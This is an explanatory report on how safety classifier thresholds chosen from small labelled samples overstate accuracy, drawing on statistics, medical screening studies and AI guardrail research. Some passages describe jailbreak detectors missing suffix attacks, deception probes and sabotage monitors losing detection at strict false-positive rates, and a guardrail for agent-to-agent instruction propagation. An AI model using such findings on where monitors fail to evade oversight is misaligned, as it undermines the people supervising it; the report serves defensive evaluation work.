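In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods predict extremes in large samples. They took requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated the probability that each would get harmful information out of a model. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones.

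One method transformed all the probabilities to remove the limits at 0 and 1, then fitted a bell curve to the results. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time. The other method used only the ten highest transformed values. It fitted a straight line relating each value to the logarithm of the share of requests above it, and extended the line to rarer requests. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and its typical error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the first method.

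A developer could try the second method on the ten highest safe scores to forecast how far L will rise. But Jones and colleagues didn't test it on classifier scores, and they warn that forecasts from only ten values depend heavily on which items happen to be in the sample.

### A few hard items

Safe items can also include a small group that the classifier gets badly wrong. Suppose 98% of safe traffic scores well below all unsafe traffic, while the other 2% has the same distribution of scores as unsafe traffic. The probability that a random sample of n safe items contains none of these hard items is 0.98^n, which is 67% for 20 items, 36% for 50 and 1.8% for 200. A developer needs 149 safe items to have a 95% chance of including at least one hard item. If hard items were ten times rarer, the developer would need about ten times as many safe items.

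A sample with no hard items always has a gap. A sample with one hard item has a gap only if that item scores below all m unsafe items, which has a probability of 1/(m + 1). Including these samples raises the chance of a gap only slightly, from 67% to 68% with 20 items per group.

Unsafe traffic could have hard items too. If 2% of it scored like ordinary safe traffic, a sample of 20 safe and 20 unsafe items would contain no hard items of either kind 45% of the time.

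A developer could add dozens of easy items with little effect on this kind of gap, and then a single hard item would usually close it. The gap between the bell curves tends to narrow over several steps, as less and less typical items turn up. The choice of threshold also matters less with the hard safe items. Between the bell curves, moving the threshold from one end of the typical gap to the other cut the false-positive rate by a factor of 35. With the hard safe items, every threshold in the empty range between ordinary safe traffic and unsafe traffic flags the same 2% of safe items. To flag fewer, the developer would have to set the threshold high enough to miss some unsafe items.

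The developer can't tell which situation applies from a gap with 20 items per group. A gap appears 95% of the time with the bell curves and 68% of the time with the hard safe items, so finding one raises the odds of the bell curves by a factor of only 1.4.

### Ten thousand harmful items

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers from existing language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B) and used them to score both a small and a very large set of harmful items. They evaluated each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from ToxiGen, a machine-generated hate speech dataset.

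They used these 200 items to choose two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful items, so the classifier catches all of them. They also scored 10,000 harmful ToxiGen items and reported the lowest score from each classifier.

| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Lowest of 100 harmful items (pessimistic threshold) | Lowest of 10,000 harmful items |
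|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

None of the classifiers had a gap on the small set, but Llama came close. At a threshold of 0.80, it caught all 100 harmful items and flagged only three of the 100 harmless ones. Without those three, it would have had a gap with its upper edge at 0.80. But at least one of the 10,000 harmful items in the larger set scored 0.003, so almost any threshold a developer would consider would miss it.

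The pessimistic thresholds were almost bound to fail on the larger set. If we pick 100 items at random from 10,000, the chance that they include the lowest-scoring one is 1%. So for any classifier with continuous scores, a threshold set at the lowest of 100 harmful scores will nearly always miss at least one harmful item among 10,000.

The size of Llama's drop is more surprising. Its lowest score fell from 1.4 to −5.8 in log-odds. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 100 items to 10,000 lowers the minimum by about 1.3 standard deviations on average. A drop of 7.2 would then require a standard deviation above 5, and a typical harmful item would need a score equivalent to odds of over a million to one that it is unsafe. This is only a rough check because single samples vary, but a small group of hard items seems a more likely explanation.

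Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the classifiers' internal activations for harmful items. For Llama, these curves put 20% of harmful items below the 0.80 threshold. If that were the true miss rate, the chance of catching all 100 items in a random sample would be about one in five billion. The bell curves therefore probably made the classifier look much worse than it is, whereas those in the study by Jones and colleagues tended to make the extremes look too mild.

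We can't infer the miss rate from the lowest score either. A score of 0.003 could belong to one odd item in 10,000 or to one of many that Llama misses.

It could also be a labelling problem. In one of the low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, the user's message is a list of sexist remarks and the reply is a rambling comment about news articles. The message is clearly offensive but the reply is harmless on its own, so the right label depends on which of the two the classifier should judge.

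Mislabelled items can close a gap even if the classifier is perfect. If one label in 200 is wrong, a set of 20 safe and 20 unsafe items has no wrong labels 82% of the time, whereas a set of 10,000 will have about 50. A developer whose gap closes as the collection grows should therefore check the labels of the items that closed it before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

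## Does a wide gap mean a safety margin?

A wide gap between safe and unsafe scores doesn't guarantee low error rates. The width of a gap depends on the scale of the scores, and the same classifier can report its scores on many scales. A gap from 0.10 to 0.90 doesn't necessarily leave more room for error than a gap from 0.001 to 0.10, even though it looks much wider.

### One gap on two scales

Converting probabilities to log-odds changes both the width of a gap and the position of its midpoint:

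| Gap in probability | Width | Midpoint | Gap in log-odds | Width | Midpoint, converted back to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −2.2 to 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.05 | −6.9 to −2.2 | 4.7 | 0.01 |

The second gap is about eight times narrower than the first in probability but slightly wider in log-odds. Its midpoint also depends on the scale. A new item with a probability of 0.03 would pass if the developer set the threshold at the midpoint in probability, but the classifier would flag it if the threshold were the midpoint in log-odds.

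Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC or the available operating points. But a transformation that stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others can give the gap any width and make its midpoint correspond to any original score inside the gap. Dividing the width by the standard deviation of the scores corrects for a change of units, but not for a nonlinear change such as converting probabilities to log-odds.

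The middle of the probability scale isn't necessarily the best place for a threshold either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, at a range of thresholds. Their F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are unsafe, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

### Scores pinned at 0 and 1

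A guard model computes a raw score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If only "safe" and "unsafe" are possible, the log-odds are the difference between their raw scores. Tripling every difference would turn probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 into 0.0014 and 0.9986. The gap would fill almost the whole scale, but the items would stay in the same order.

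Some guard models routinely produce scores like this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. If such a model makes no errors on a sample, the gap will almost certainly be close to 1, whatever the model's true error rate.

An item's score can also easily cross the gap. When the model reasoned afresh about the same item, its verdict differed between two runs 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% of the time for images. Since so few scores lie between the extremes, most of these items' scores probably moved from one end of the scale to the other.

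Pinned scores also make strict thresholds impossible. If 3% of safe items tie at the top score, a threshold below that score flags all of them, and a threshold at that score flags nothing. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

A model can classify well and still make errors far from the threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted how often guard models were wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, made substantially more of these errors than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

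### Fitting a curve to separated scores

A developer might hope to avoid choosing a threshold by hand by fitting a logistic curve, which estimates the probability that an item with score s is unsafe:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(s − c)))

The slope b sets how steep the curve is, and c is the crossing point, where the probability is 50%. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the b and c that make the observed labels most probable.

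If the sample has a gap, this method has no finite answer. In the twelve-item example, where the gap runs from 0.31 to 0.58, a curve with a slope of 100 gives the observed labels a joint probability of 98.2% if it crosses at 0.35 and 99.9997% if it crosses at 0.445. With a slope of 1,000, both are practically 100%. At every crossing point inside the gap, a steeper curve fits better, and the fit is perfect in the limit. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) cites the general theorem, proved by Albert and Anderson in 1984, that at least one estimate is infinite exactly when the data are completely or quasi-completely separated.

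Software may still print an answer. Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026) note in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* that the printed values depend on when the program stops searching. For example, Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of each NBA team from 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs, so their estimated strength should have been minus infinity, but the program printed −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Taken at face value, those numbers give no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

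The training algorithm can also determine the crossing point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies gradient descent, which improves a classifier's weights in small steps. On separated data, the weights grow without limit, but their direction slowly approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary furthest from the nearest items. For a single score, that boundary is the midpoint of the gap.

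This result assumes a classifier without a constant term. Developers often add one by giving every item an extra input of 1. Gradient descent then approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, including the constant's weight, so the curve may not cross at the midpoint. For a gap from −1 to 9 in log-odds, it crosses at 1 instead of the midpoint, 4. If the developer first subtracts 4 from every score, the curve crosses at the midpoint.

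Giving one kind of error more weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a false alarm counts k times as much as a miss. For a steep curve with slope b, the best crossing point is about ln(k)/(2b) above the midpoint, so the shift shrinks toward zero as the slope grows. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, saw something similar in neural networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They tried weights from 256:1 to 1:256, and for most of these ratios the effect faded as training went on. A penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect, but its size then depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the error weights.

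### What Firth's correction can repair

Firth's correction is a standard remedy for separation. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood + ½ log det(XᵀWX)

X is the table of inputs, with a column of ones for the constant. W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each item, which shrinks towards zero as the prediction p approaches 0 or 1. The penalty is therefore larger for very steep curves. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the estimates are always finite. Using this penalty is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior.

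For the twelve items, Firth's correction gives a slope of about 7.6 and a crossing point of about 0.465. The safe item at 0.31 then has about a 24% probability of being unsafe. This is more sensible than an infinitely steep curve, but the slope is finite only because of the penalty, and other penalties or priors would give different curves.

The correction also pulls predictions towards 50%, which is a problem when one outcome is rare. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 5 of 100 people in one group and 1 of 5 in another have the outcome. The correction raises the predicted rate from 5% to 5.44% in the first group and from 20% to 25% in the second. The paper proposes two modifications, FLIC and FLAC, that make the average prediction match the overall rate in the sample again.

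Half of the twelve items in the sample are unsafe, but in real traffic the rate might be one message in 1,000. Adjusting the Firth curve for that rate would move its crossing point to about 1.37, above the highest possible score of 1. A message with a score of 1 would have only about a 6% chance of being unsafe. That estimate depends heavily on the curve's slope, which came largely from the penalty.

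A finite estimate can also be very uncertain. In *What Blood Pressure Does Not Reveal*, a study of intimate partner violence, all 91 participants aged 36 to 49 reported at least one of the behaviours studied. Firth's correction gave an odds ratio of 485.80 for this group compared with the youngest, with a 95% interval from 24.98 to 9,447.76. The usual intervals can also fail. Kosmidis and Firth point out that if the true slope is steep enough, no possible sample gives an interval that contains it.

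Another option is to collect more data until the separation disappears. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec et al.) found that this worked adequately but used data less efficiently than applying Firth's correction to the original sample. However, the paper evaluated estimates of the curve. A developer who needs to know a threshold's error rates still needs more items.

### The case for the midpoint

The midpoint is as far as possible from the nearest safe and unsafe items. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the general argument for this kind of choice: standard mathematical bounds imply that classifiers with large margins do well on new data.

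The midpoint of the gap works well for the bell curves used earlier, with means of 0 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1. When each sample has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the midpoint averages 2.5 across samples. That is the best threshold if safe and unsafe items are equally common in use and both kinds of error are equally bad. With 20 items per group, the midpoint's standard deviation is only about 0.37.

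If the costs or the traffic are unequal, the best threshold for these curves is

2.5 + ln(R)/5

where R is the number of safe items per unsafe item, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. With one unsafe message in 1,000 and equal costs, the best threshold is 3.88. This is above the typical gap, which ran from 1.87 to 3.13, and it misses 13% of unsafe messages. If a miss costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is back at 2.5.

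The midpoint of the gap can be close to the best threshold even when safe and unsafe scores have unequal spread. Suppose the unsafe scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, while the safe scores stay the same. With 20 items per group, the average midpoint is 3.07, and the best threshold is 2.84 if both errors are equally bad and both groups are equally common. But a threshold of 3.07 misses 0.7% of unsafe items and flags only 0.1% of safe ones, so a threshold equally far from both edges of the gap doesn't protect equally against both errors.

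Unequal sample sizes can move the midpoint a long way. Suppose safe scores have a mean of 0, unsafe scores have a mean of 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With 20 items per group, the average midpoint is 3.0, and a threshold there misses 0.13% of unsafe items. Adding 980 safe items raises the highest safe score and moves the average midpoint to 3.69, where the miss rate is 1.0%. That is nearly eight times as high, even though the unsafe items haven't changed.

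Researchers disagree about how to adjust for this. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) recommends leaving more room next to the smaller group, while *Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving more room next to the larger one. For 1,000 safe and 20 unsafe items, the 2019 formula, as Cortes and colleagues state it, puts the threshold 27% of the way up the gap, and the 2025 formula puts it 79% of the way up.

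Cortes and colleagues explain that the two methods minimise different quantities. The 2019 paper minimises the average of the two groups' error rates, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. Cortes and colleagues minimise the total number of errors, assuming that new items have the same mix as the sample. A safety developer may want neither method, because labelled collections often contain a much larger share of unsafe items than real traffic, and the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful.

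Another problem is that a gap between training scores can disappear on new data. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, fitted a maximum-margin classifier to 10,000 simulated items with 4,000 features each. 15% of the items were in the smaller group. The training scores had a gap, but the scores of new items overlapped. Fitting had moved every training score that would otherwise have fallen inside the gap, or on the wrong side of it, to the gap's edge. More than half of the smaller group ended up there. The same pattern appeared in real data, including film reviews.

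### Scores packed near the threshold

Scores can also bunch together on new data, so that a small change in the threshold has a large effect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) in a model's internal activity. On Llama-2, one detector, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA, a family of attacks that add a specially designed suffix to a harmful request. It detected 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

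The false-positive rates come from 500 safe prompts, so the change is just 11 more false alarms. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, detection would have risen only from about 73% to 79%.

The SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, but that probably isn't the main reason their scores are so similar. When Tehabsim and colleagues applied the same attack to 850 different requests, MTK still detected only 11.2% of them at the lower false-positive rate.

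A small sample could easily miss this. A test with 20 of these safe prompts and any number of the original SAA prompts would show a gap about one time in five, because that is how often all 20 would score below every attack. Every threshold in that gap would have a false-positive rate of at least about 7.6%.

Probes for deception show how much detection can vary when the AUROC is high. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which a probe had an AUROC above 0.998 at separating deceptive responses from control responses. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of the control responses, the probe still missed 4% of the deceptive ones on one dataset. Bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.998 would also give a miss rate of about 4%, so the misses aren't a sign of unusual scores.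 A classifier that good, tested on 20 items per group, would show a gap more often than not.

Later results are mixed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. If the scores for each class followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give detection rates of about 79% and 71%. This comparison is rough because the false-positive rates are for single turns and the detection rates are for whole runs. Still, a threshold strict enough to cut false positives from 2% to 1% of neutral turns missed a further 38% of all deceptive runs.

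*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for probes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than either a separate language model acting as a monitor or the agent monitoring itself. The probes' advantage looked smaller when measured by AUROC on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests.

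## How far off are cut-offs chosen on small samples?

Medical researchers have measured this problem for tests that produce a number. Studies of such tests often use the cut-off that best separates the sick and healthy people in their sample. For one depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the cut-offs chosen this way in samples of 100 people ranged from 2 to 21. On average, the questionnaire also looked more accurate in these samples than it is.

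### Why the chosen cut-off looks too good

The most common method is to pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index:

J = detection rate − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect cut-off and 0 for a useless one. In medical papers, sensitivity means the detection rate and specificity means one minus the false-positive rate.

In a large population, lowering the cut-off catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones. In a small sample, there may happen to be no healthy people just below some cut-off, so lowering it seems to add no false positives. Maximising J tends to select cut-offs in ranges that are empty of healthy people by chance. New patients will include healthy people who score in those ranges, and the test will flag them. A gap is the extreme case, because no one in the sample scores between the two groups.

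For a cut-off fixed in advance, the sample value of J is correct on average. But the highest J in a sample is always at least as high as the sample's J at the population's best cut-off, so on average it is too high. The chosen cut-off also can't do better in the population than the best one does. Therefore:

average highest J in a sample ≥ J of the population's best cut-off ≥ average true J of the chosen cut-offs

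The total overstatement is the difference between the first quantity and the last. The studies below measure only the difference between the first and the second, so they understate how far a chosen cut-off's performance will fall short on new data.

### A simulated blood test

In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated a test whose results were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 100 for healthy people and 120 for sick people. The best cut-off was therefore 110, with a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. For each setting, they drew 2,000 samples and picked the cut-off with the highest J in each sample.

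With 20 sick and 20 healthy people, the median estimates of sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. With 100 of each, they were 86%. Estimates were more than five percentage points too high in about 60% of the smaller samples and 27% of the larger ones. Only about one in 260 of the smaller samples would have a gap, but in those the chosen cut-off would seem to make no errors.

The shape of the curves had little effect on the average bias at a given sample size. The bias was smaller when the test's true accuracy was close to 100%, because an estimate can't exceed 100% and so has less room to be too high.

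Leeflang and colleagues also looked for the bias in five published reviews of real tests. They compared the studies' diagnostic odds ratios, meaning the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. The ratio was 1.71 times as high in studies that chose the cut-off from their own data as in studies that fixed it beforehand. That is like reporting sensitivity and specificity as 87.4% instead of 84%. The 95% interval ran from 1.04 to 2.82, and the two kinds of study may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation.

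### Two depression questionnaires

Two later studies used real patients' scores instead of simulated ones. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) drew random samples from a population of 13,255 people who had taken the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), with 1,000 samples at each of four sizes. In the whole population, the best rule was to flag anyone scoring 11 or more.

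The cut-off that looked best ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100, 6 to 16 in samples of 200, 6 to 14 in samples of 500 and 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. It matched the correct cut-off, 11, in 30%, 35%, 53% and 71% of samples respectively.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with a larger population and another questionnaire, the PHQ-9. They combined 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression. The best cut-off in this population was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

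Only 17% of the samples of 100 participants gave a cut-off of 8, and 45% gave one within a point of 8. The cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21. With 1,000 participants, 33% of samples gave 8, 79% came within a point of it, and the range was 5 to 11.

The table shows how many percentage points the average estimates were from the population's values at its best cut-off. The figures for J combine the errors in sensitivity and specificity.

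| Participants | EPDS sensitivity | EPDS specificity | EPDS J | PHQ-9 sensitivity | PHQ-9 specificity | PHQ-9 J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.5 | −1.3 | +5.2 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 |
| 200 | +4.2 | −1.1 | +3.1 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| 500 | +1.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| 1,000 | +1.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |

If neighbouring cut-offs have almost the same J, researchers will often pick the wrong one from a sample, but the mistake will do patients little harm. Such close J values may be why the PHQ-9 samples led to the best cut-off less often than the EPDS samples did, even with 1,000 people.

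Variation in cut-offs between small samples can mislead researchers who compare studies. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the best-looking cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for the population they studied. Researchers often conclude that different groups of patients need different cut-offs. But the resampling studies found widely varying cut-offs within a single population, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

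### Fixing the cut-off beforehand

Levis and colleagues also applied a cut-off of 8 to every sample. The average sensitivity and specificity were within 0.8 percentage points of the population's values at every sample size. Individual small samples still gave inaccurate estimates, but these were about as likely to be too low as too high. So the bias came from choosing the cut-off and measuring its accuracy on the same people.

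*A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025) calls this threshold overfitting and argues that researchers seldom acknowledge it. Reviewers often miss it too. QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for judging the quality of diagnostic accuracy studies, covers whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, but some reviewers are satisfied if a paper simply states a threshold. Arredondo Montero recommends that researchers declare whether they fixed the threshold beforehand, justify it, validate it on independent data and report results at other thresholds, and that reviewers apply the checklist properly. The article is a narrative review, so it doesn't establish how common these mistakes are.

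Some studies still test cut-offs on the same patients used to derive them. *Prognostic nutritional index and inflammatory indices as predictors of perioperative infection*, a study of patients with Cushing syndrome, did this with cut-offs such as 51.4 and 745.5. A 2026 commentary criticises this and considers the exact cut-offs preliminary, but accepts that the direction of the associations is informative.

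### Why sensitivity was overstated more

About 10% of the PHQ-9 population had depression, so a sample of 100 included about 10 people with depression and 90 without. Misclassifying one person with depression changes sensitivity by 10 percentage points, while misclassifying one person without it changes specificity by about 1. At a cut-off of 8, the standard error is about 12.5 points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity. Choosing the cut-off with the highest sum of the two therefore mostly selects for sensitivity that is high by chance. A sample of 1,000 includes about 100 people with depression, which reduces the standard error of sensitivity to 4 points.

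The simulations by Leeflang and colleagues support this explanation. When 10% of the simulated people were sick, the bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity. When 90% were sick, the bias was 2.2 points for sensitivity and 6.7 for specificity.

The number of cases may not be the whole explanation, since specificity in the PHQ-9 samples was hardly biased. Levis and colleagues also point to how the scores were distributed. People with depression had widely spread scores averaging 13, while three-quarters of people without depression scored 6 or less. Lowering the cut-off in a sample can therefore often raise sensitivity a lot while reducing specificity only a little.

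Individual samples also had large errors in specificity, in both directions, that mostly cancelled out in the average. Specificity was 16 to 17 percentage points below the population's figure for a cut-off of 8 in samples where the chosen cut-off was 5 or less, and 9 to 11 points above it where the chosen cut-off was 11 or more. Much of this difference is real, because a lower cut-off flags more healthy people. The optimism is clearer in samples where the chosen cut-off was exactly 8, the right one. Even these overstated its sensitivity on average, because 8 tended to be chosen when it happened to work unusually well on the sample's own cases.

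### Methods that reduce the optimism

Leeflang and colleagues tried several corrections on samples of 40. One fitted a bell curve to each group and calculated the cut-off and its accuracy from the curves. When the true distributions were bell curves, this gave estimates of about 85%, close to the true 84%. When they were skewed, it underestimated sensitivity by 2 to 13 percentage points and overestimated specificity by 7 or 8, which was sometimes worse than no correction.

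The errors in sensitivity and specificity, added up across five scenarios, came to 59 points for the bell curves, 23 for a smoothed ROC curve and 20 for gamma curves, a more flexible family that can be skewed. The total was 29 for leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses the cut-off without one person, tests it on that person and repeats this for everyone. As a rule of thumb, Leeflang and colleagues recommend at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without, though 27% of their samples of that size still overstated accuracy by more than five points.

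*cutpointr* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2020) presents an R package with several smoothing methods and a bootstrap, which chooses a new cut-off in each resample and tests it on the people left out. *An introduction to cutpointr* (Thiele, 2025) applies the bootstrap to questionnaire scores from 532 people, 36 of whom had attempted suicide. Over 1,000 resamples, the chosen cut-off ranged from 1 to 4. Sensitivity averaged 90% in the resamples and 86% on the people left out, while specificity was 86% in both. As in the depression studies, the overestimated rate was the one based on fewer people.

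Leave-one-out can reveal some of the optimism in a gap, depending on where the developer puts the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest safe score, which is 0.31 in the twelve-item example. Removing that item lowers the threshold to 0.19, so the classifier flags the item when it is tested. Removing any other safe item leaves the threshold at 0.31, so the estimated false-positive rate is 1/6. With n distinct safe scores, the estimate is always 1/n, which equals the average false-positive rate for a threshold set at the highest of n − 1 safe scores.

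If the rule is to use the midpoint, leave-one-out testing gives no errors on the same twelve items. The midpoint moves to 0.385 without the safe item at 0.31 and to 0.525 without the unsafe item at 0.58, and both items still fall on the correct side. A developer could avoid the bias by testing the threshold on separate items, but would have fewer items for choosing it.

### What carries over to safety classifiers

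Choosing a safety threshold on a small labelled sample follows the same procedure, so it also makes error rates look lower than they will be on new data. If the sample has 1,000 safe items and 20 unsafe ones, the estimated miss rate is likely to be further off than the estimated false-alarm rate, because it is based on only 20 items. Two teams using the same classifier may choose different thresholds because their samples differ by chance, so the different thresholds alone are weak evidence that their traffic differs.

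The size of the bias in the depression questionnaires doesn't carry over to a classifier that usually shows a gap in small samples, because the questionnaires make many errors even at their best cut-offs and such a classifier may be much more accurate. For the earlier bell curves with means 5 standard deviations apart, the midpoint chosen from 20 items per group has average error rates of about 1%. When the sample shows a gap, both rates appear to be zero, so the sample overstates accuracy by only about one percentage point. On 100,000 safe messages, however, an error rate of about 1% means about 1,000 false alarms.

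The error can be larger if the sample missed a group of hard items, though the earlier 95% bound of 13.9% for 20 safe items still applies. Unlike many safety test sets, the medical samples were also random draws from the population that the researchers compared them with.

Another difference is the number of equally good cut-offs. The PHQ-9 has only 28 possible scores, and when two or more cut-offs tied for the highest J, as sometimes happens, Levis and colleagues picked one at random. With continuous scores, every threshold inside a gap has a J of exactly 1, so the choice depends entirely on a tie-breaking rule.

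### How software breaks the tie

Developers may use such a rule without noticing, because the software applies it automatically. Thiele and Hirschfeld compared R packages and found that pROC returns midpoints between neighbouring scores, while ROCR, OptimalCutpoints and ThresholdROC don't. Their own package lets the user choose. They warn that these seemingly minor details matter in small datasets.

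The *roc_curve* function in scikit-learn, a Python library, uses observed scores as possible thresholds and flags items that score at or above the threshold. For the twelve items, the only error-free threshold it returns is therefore 0.58, the lowest unsafe score. If a developer uses 0.58 in a system that flags only scores above the threshold, the system will miss the unsafe item at 0.58, and the miss rate on the sample will be 1/6 instead of zero.

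The table compares three rules. The error rates are averages over samples of 20 items per group drawn from the bell curves, including the few samples without a gap.

| Rule | Threshold for the twelve items | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe score, flag above it | 0.31 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Midpoint | 0.445 | about 1% | about 1% |
| Lowest unsafe score, flag at or above it | 0.58 | 0.3% | 4.8% |

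The rules that use an edge of the gap give different thresholds as the sample grows. For these bell curves, the lowest unsafe score averages 3.46 with 10 unsafe items, 3.13 with 20 and 2.75 with 50. A developer who kept adding items could see the threshold fall and wrongly conclude that unsafe messages were becoming harder to detect.

Thiele found a similar bias in simulations with overlapping bell curves. Using an observed score as the cut-off and flagging everything at or above it made the cut-off too high on average. Using midpoints instead removed the bias. The simulated curves had equal widths, a condition under which midpoints work well.

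Weighting one kind of error more heavily doesn't break the tie either. pROC can maximise sensitivity + r × specificity, where r depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other and on how common positive cases are. Inside a gap, sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so every threshold there scores 1 + r.

The weights start to matter when safe and unsafe scores overlap. Suppose the safe item at 0.31 had scored 0.63 instead. A threshold of 0.385 would flag one of the six safe items and miss no unsafe ones, while 0.685 would flag no safe items and miss one of the six unsafe ones. Both thresholds have the same J, and pROC's "best" option can return more than one threshold, according to its manual. The better choice is 0.385 if a miss is worse than a false alarm and the two kinds of item are equally common.

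## How does the choice of test items create or remove a gap?

The calculations so far mostly assume that test items are drawn at random from the messages the classifier will score in use. But developers often take items from public datasets, write their own, or leave out the ones that are hard to label. Any of these choices can produce a gap between safe and unsafe scores that doesn't exist in use, and collecting more items the same way won't remove it.

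If safe traffic includes several kinds of message, the overall false-positive rate is a weighted average:

false-positive rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each w is the share of safe traffic made up of one kind of message, and each r is the false-positive rate for that kind. Whoever assembles a test set also sets these shares, knowingly or not. If a kind is missing from the test set, its share is zero and its errors are not counted in the result.

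### One guardrail and four kinds of safe reply

A November 2026 test shows how much the mix of test items can matter. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examined DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to catch malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. DonkeyRail scores an agent's email reply by how much its wording overlaps with the emails the agent looked up. A reply that copies a planted instruction should score high, but so should a reply that quotes an email at the user's request.

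Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 harmless replies of four kinds. The table gives the number that DonkeyRail flagged at its default threshold of 0.5.

| Kind of reply | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0/48 | 0/48 |
| Paraphrase | 2/48 | 2/48 |
| Authorised quotation | 37/48 | 48/48 |
| Authorised reuse of a whole text | 31/48 | 48/48 |
| All | 70/192 | 98/192 |

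A developer testing DonkeyRail would measure a false alarm rate of 0% using only ordinary replies and 100% using only Sol's quotations. Luna's numbers are lower partly because it often failed to do the task, and only 22 of its 48 quotations contained the full text. DonkeyRail flagged every reply that reproduced the whole text as asked, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol.

Xiao points out that Sol's overall false-positive rate of 51% isn't an estimate for real email, because half of the test replies involved heavy copying. If only 2% of Sol's replies involved heavy copying and the rest were ordinary, the rate would be about 2%.

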